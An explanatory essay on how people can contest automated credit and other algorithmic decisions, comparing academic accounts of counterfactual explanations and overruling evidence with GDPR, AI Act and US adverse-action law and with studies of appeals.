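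The remaining kind of evidence is a fact that the model did not use. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student can produce early drafts and handwritten notes. A loan applicant who missed a payment might show that they were in hospital that week. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" if considering it would change the epistemically correct decision. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, under which people should base their beliefs on everything they know, and offer a proof that using more features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

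The proof works only if the bank's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance, and 100 applicants each appear to have a 94% chance. It approves them all, and about six default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 88% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 44 of whom would have repaid, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 6 to 44. The bank still gains if a default costs it nine times as much as a lost customer, because the six defaults it avoids would have cost as much as losing 54 customers, and it loses only 44. The conclusion does hold for people who appeal against a refusal, because new evidence can then only turn refusals into approvals, and only when the applicant is very likely to repay.

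In practice, the bank has no model that includes hospital stays, so someone has to judge how much the new fact matters. Applicants will also mention the facts that help them and leave out the rest, so a loan officer has to ask what a favourable fact shows, given that the applicant chose to report it.

### Where the two papers disagree

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, mainly because they set a lower standard for them. For a decision to be contestable, they require only enough information to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The information must show a serious possibility of error. The applicant who would have got a loan by asking for 38 marks more can't prove that the refusal was wrong, but could reasonably ask a person to check it.

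The papers also consider different grounds for complaint. Suppose a bank's model would have approved a woman's application if she had been a man. The refusal could still be epistemically correct by Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions, if sex helped to predict repayment in the bank's data. Huang and Grote think this counterfactual can be enough for her to demand a review, even if a smaller change, such as an extra year in her job, would also have got her the loan. Huang and Grote's account is more useful here, because her complaint is that the bank shouldn't have used her sex at all, however well it predicts repayment.

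The papers disagree less than they seem to about another of their cases. A hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and according to the counterfactual, the risk would have been low if he weren't vegan. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. Huang and Grote treat the counterfactual as the basis of his challenge. It helps him identify which assumption to challenge, but his diagnosis defeats the prediction, and Freiesleben and colleagues would count that diagnosis as overruling evidence.

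Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals that the institution selects, since it can pick harmless ones. They propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test them on the model a limited number of times. The applicant with the false record could then learn that the score would have been 1.7 with no missed payments. Freiesleben and colleagues' what-if access is nearly the same, but they want it mainly for testing corrected data, while Huang and Grote also want people to use it to look for discrimination.

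The number of queries has to be limited because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. Four well-chosen scores are enough to work out the bank's whole three-term rule. But a search for discrimination can take many queries. A model might treat white applicants and male applicants like everyone else but favour white men, so people have to test combinations as well as single characteristics. For *n* yes-or-no characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, counting single characteristics, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Even a full search would miss a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, because changing the recorded race would have no effect.

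People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the model and have seen earlier complaints could help them decide, but this adds to the cost. They don't say how much cost is reasonable.

For a bank, the two accounts fit together fairly well as stages of an appeal. A suspicious counterfactual would be enough for a human review, and the reviewer would then check the data, the other models and any new facts before upholding or reversing the decision.

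### Rights under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some of this information. Article 15 lets them obtain a copy of their data and "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

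The Court of Justice of the EU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment makes it hard for a lender to avoid these duties by having another company calculate the score. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. If a loan officer gives the score little weight, however, Article 22 may not apply.

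The Court of Justice of the EU then ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her equal weight and gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

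The court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result, mainly so that they can contest the decision. However complex the system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand. Sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough.

The judgment also bears on the dispute about counterfactuals. The court said a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This seems to require less than Freiesleben and colleagues do, since they argue that standard XAI explanations alone can't satisfy the right to contest. But the court treated access to the data as a separate right under Article 15. An applicant who uses both rights has enough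 to win the loan case, because they get a copy of the record, which shows the false missed payment, and an explanation of what difference it made.

The other kinds of evidence have less support in the law. Overruling facts fit the right to express one's point of view. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR could also cover disagreement between models, because under one of its recitals organisations should minimise the risk of errors. The 2025 judgment doesn't establish that the GDPR covers such disagreement.

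Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An independent body can therefore check whether the explanation is true, even if the applicant can't. The ruling also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

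Using these rights can take too long to help an applicant who needs a loan this year. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the woman hadn't received a proper explanation. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a part of the Digital Omnibus separate from the AI Act amendments. One proposal was to rewrite Article 22, which campaigners thought would weaken it. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that member states' first draft appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White wrote in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only once the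 European Parliament had agreed its own position. The changes were still proposals in mid-November, so Articles 15 and 22 continued to apply in their existing form.

Changes to the right of access could matter as much as changes to Article 22, because people use access requests to gather evidence. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that Uber drivers have used these requests to defend their rights as workers, and that, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

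Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision. People can ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one that scores creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give people a right to have the decision reversed, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

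It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. Digital Watch reports in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* that member states confirmed a compromise on the AI Act amendments in May 2026, and the requirements for credit-scoring systems now start in December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so it arguably began to apply in August 2026 as originally planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

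### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American law gives credit applicants less explanation but a more direct way to correct their data. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the regulation's official commentary. A notice might therefore list "payment history" without stating what record would have been enough.

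If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute anything inaccurate, and the agency must investigate, normally within 30 days. For the applicant with the false missed payment, this may be more useful than a counterfactual, because the notice cites the payment record, the report shows the false entry, and the applicant can dispute it with the agency. But correcting the report doesn't oblige the lender to reverse its decision, so the applicant may have to apply again.

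### What happens when people can appeal

There is some evidence on how people feel about explanations and appeals, but very little on whether explanations help people win their appeals. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports how 267 people reacted to an imagined loan decision. The study varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result. Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness (what people are told), and the chance to contest improved ratings of procedural fairness (how the decision is made). Human oversight had no detectable effect on either.

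So explanations and ways to appeal don't seem to substitute for each other. However, people were rating a scenario, and nobody had to write an appeal or wait for an answer. People might rate a process just as highly if the bank never read the appeals. Ineffective control settings similarly made some social media users more satisfied.

An earlier experiment did ask people to appeal, with less favourable results. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several ways of appealing against automated decisions to remove social media content. None made people feel more in control, or see the decisions as fairer or more accountable, than having no appeal at all. In their appeals, people objected to the particular decision, but also to the use of automation and the purpose of moderating content. An appeal process that can only correct individual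 errors cannot address objections to automation or to the purpose of moderation. The results may differ from the loan study's because of the setting, or because people think better of an appeal before they have to use it.

For people with few resources, the main obstacles may have little to do with the explanation. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people follow up on and contest decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They found that people faced serious barriers and often depended on charity workers or lawyers to get past them. This supports Huang and Grote's idea of case workers. The barriers also led Karusala and colleagues to argue that institutions should do more to prevent wrongful refusals.

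A rough calculation shows why prevention might help more than a better appeal process. Suppose that a bank wrongly refuses 100 people because of errors in their records. If 20% of them discover the error, half of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, then

100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8

people get their loans. Making every appeal succeed would raise this to 10. If the bank instead showed all applicants their records before deciding, and 60% of those with errors noticed and corrected them, 60 people would get the right decision without having to appeal.
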